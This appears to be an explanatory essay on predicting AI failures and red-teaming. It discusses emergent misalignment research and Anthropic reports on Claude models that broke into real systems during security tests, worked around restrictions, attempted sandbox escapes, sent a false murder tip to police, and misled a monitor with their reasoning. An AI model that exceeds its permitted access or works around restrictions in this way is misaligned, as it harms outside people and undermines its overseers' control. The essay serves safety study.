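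Before publishing their paper on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his coauthors showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). Some people later said they had expected the effect all along. *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of them were misremembering, and quotes Evans's reply that the people surveyed had not known the results.

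In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls it a "little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. The survey also asked how surprising a result would be rather than how probable, so nobody can score its forecasts the way experimenters score stated beliefs.

The effect was also inconsistent. In an interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety, Evans discussed rates of 6% on questions the researchers had fixed in advance and 20% on questions they had selected because the behavior was common there. Someone who predicted a normal answer to every question in the first set would have been right 94% of the time. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, objects that the most dramatic figures depend on such selection. That is a fair criticism of the figures, but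 the original model had given essentially no such answers in thousands of samples, and red-teamers need to foresee rare failures too.

Betley's team found the effect by accident while testing whether models can describe their own habits. They asked the retrained model to rate how well aligned it was from 0 to 100, and it gave itself a low score. Betley wondered whether that could be true and tried some open-ended questions. Evans was skeptical at first and suspected that the training had simply broken the model. The clue came from the model's description of itself, although such descriptions have mostly been poor guides to what models will do.

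Later experiments made the effect easier to forecast. Training on secure code produced almost no misalignment, and the effect mostly disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Training on other kinds of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, also produced it. But knowing about the effect did not let people predict everywhere it would appear. Evans describes a later case in which Anthropic found some unintended misalignment in models it had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones.

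### Tests that did not go as planned

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic had not foreseen anything this serious from its earlier testing. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's bounds.

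Anthropic had already seen milder cases of these tendencies, in which models pursued a task recklessly or interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. As with the ring attacks on KataGo, the general weakness was easier to foresee than the conditions that would trigger it.

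Explaining the incidents afterward was difficult too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) initially suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, after its researchers restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the situation was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

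Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added more clues that the target was real, the model still engaged the company's system in about two thirds of reruns. When they added clues that it lacked permission, it did so in 23% of reruns in one version and none in another. A forecaster who expected the model to stop once it knew the target was real would have been wrong, because its choice depended more on whether it believed it had permission.

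A configuration mistake can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, ten runs would have a 90% chance of showing the behavior at least once, so the failure was easy to find under the right conditions.

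The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, were less severe. They included models getting around restrictions on data and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam.

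The test's designers tried to prevent harm by telling the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Perhaps a false tip counts as destructive, but the designers evidently hadn't thought of that case.

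Anthropic calls most of the October behavior "persistence", meaning that when a model can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Someone who assumed the models were optimizers that cared only about finishing the task might have predicted this better than someone who expected an obedient assistant. But that assumption would have failed in one of the security incidents, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times and broke into outside systems only after its first attempt to abort the task had failed.

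These cases are all failures, so they can't show how often the designers' expectations were right. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The September assessment is more informative because it reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four incidents, though many of those runs probably never had a chance to reach a real system.

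Anthropic also made a poor forecast while training Mythos 5. It trained one version with some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy, and Anthropic wasn't confident that it could predict their other effects. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and it did only slightly worse on the alignment tests. Anthropic now considers this a mistake, because later experiments suggested that such tasks reduce biased reasoning and probably don't cause much laziness.

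### What people and programs each found

Automated tests reproduced the security incidents well once Anthropic knew what to look for. Anthropic used an automated auditor, an AI program that simulates situations and tries to draw out bad behavior. The auditor recreated the main conditions of the incidents and, in a separate test, gave models tasks they could complete only by breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

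| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

At Mythos 5's rate of 82% in the security exercise, even two runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem. But results from one test were a poor guide to results from the other. The correlation between the eight models' rankings on the two tests is exactly zero, and Mythos 5.1, third worst in the first column, did best in the second. Eight models are too few to prove that the tests are unrelated, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order.

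Programs also read far more transcripts than people could. Anthropic's first automated search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering records for outside investigators, and then found the fourth incident. The later scan covered thousands of times as many transcripts and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, but found only the same four incidents.

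An automated reader can make the same mistake as a human one. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's investigators had trusted the same reasoning too much in July.

These cases suggest that programs are better at covering many runs, while people often notice what is worth looking for. KataGo's weakness is a clear exception, because a program found it. None of the cases had people and programs do the same task with the same resources, so we can't tell which finds more failures for a given effort. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes one way to combine the two. Its researchers collect concrete failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

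### How red-teaming differs from a small game

Some differences between the laboratory and practice make red-teaming harder than the experiments, and others make it easier.

| | Small games | Red-teaming | Laboratory results probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Money or points, usually known | Uncertain, and perhaps not what designers intended | Overstate skill |
| Options | Usually few enough to list | Countless | Overstate skill |
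| Feedback | Often none until the end | Quick in a test, slow or absent after release | Understate skill in tests, overstate it elsewhere |
| Repetition | From one round to a few hundred | As many runs as the budget allows | Understate skill |
| Reaction to being tested | Almost none | The model may recognize a test | Overstate skill |
| What counts as success | Predicting a particular choice | Finding a failure that matters | Understate skill |

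Of these differences, repetition probably helps red-teamers most. Players in the race game improved greatly in twenty rounds, and a red-teamer, unlike those players, can return a model to exactly the same point and change one piece of evidence. But experience with one model can lose its value when a new one arrives.

A model's reaction to being tested is the hardest difference to allow for, because it can bias results in either direction. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse if it decides that nothing it does is real. In the auditor's security exercise, every run with severe harm involved a model that correctly believed the situation was fake in some way. So the 82% could be too high or too low as a forecast of what Mythos 5 would do in a real system.

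Simulated workplaces raise the same problem. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which a model helped a fictional junior employee leak evidence to outsiders. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, warned against relying on the simulation to predict how Claude would behave in a real workplace.

These differences make it reasonable to doubt that small games tell us anything about red-teaming. The experiments test whether people can work out the best move of a player with a known goal. A language model often isn't such a player, and a red-teamer mostly wants to know when it will go wrong. The Go expert beat KataGo even though he couldn't have predicted most of its moves. Nobody has measured how much each difference matters, so we can't convert the share of students who failed in a ring game into a failure rate for professional testers.

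This argument is right about the failure rates, but we can still learn something from the experiments about how people choose what to test. Subjects in small games knew the payoffs and could list every option, yet many, like Esponda and Vespa's voters, failed to work through cases they hadn't seen. A tester has to imagine situations with much less information than those subjects had. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* draws a similar lesson from Betley's survey, which it treats as evidence of an alarming gap in our understanding of alignment.

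The resemblance doesn't prove that the cause is the same. Anthropic's testers may have reasoned well about every situation they considered and run out of time before reaching the one that mattered. In that case, better reasoning would help less than a larger and more varied set of tests.

### Which aids are likely to help?

The laboratory evidence is strongest for letting people see moves in sequence, which helped both Rey-Biel's students and Esponda and Vespa's voters. For a red-teamer, the closest equivalent is to run a model step by step and watch, instead of imagining the whole run in advance. A red-teamer can also restart a model from the middle of a transcript, but Anthropic cautions that a single step taken after another model's actions may not show what the model would do on its own.

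Training helps people apply a known method, as it did with backward induction and iterated elimination. Red-teaming has no method for finding every failure, so the closest equivalent to that training is studying past failures. KataGo's continuing losses to new ring attacks suggest that this might help mainly with failures that closely resemble the old ones. Whether human testers generalize better than KataGo is an open question.

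The experiments give little support for having testers play both sides, taking the model's role as well as their own. Students in the ring games played every position, but most still failed to solve the whole ring, and many overbidders kept overbidding when they played against their own past bids. Taking the model's role could also mislead testers, because language models often play differently from people.

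The evidence for red-teaming in groups is indirect. Teams in beauty contests learned from results faster than individuals, and red-teamers get plenty of results to learn from. Expecting teams to be better at imagining failures nobody has seen is an extrapolation. Members of a group can also all make the same mistake, as the Göttingen school class did in the newspaper contest. People with different backgrounds might avoid some shared mistakes, but none of these experiments tested that.

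Planning for the worst case can limit harm without predicting what the model will choose. Anthropic believes the four security incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But the planner still has to know what the model is able to do. A short list of permitted actions, if the software enforces it, blocks even actions nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden actions cannot do. This is an inference from cases like the police tip, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of list.

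Caution has a downside here, as it did in Halevy and colleagues' games. In October 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. In the meantime, it can't use those evaluations to test how its models behave on real websites.
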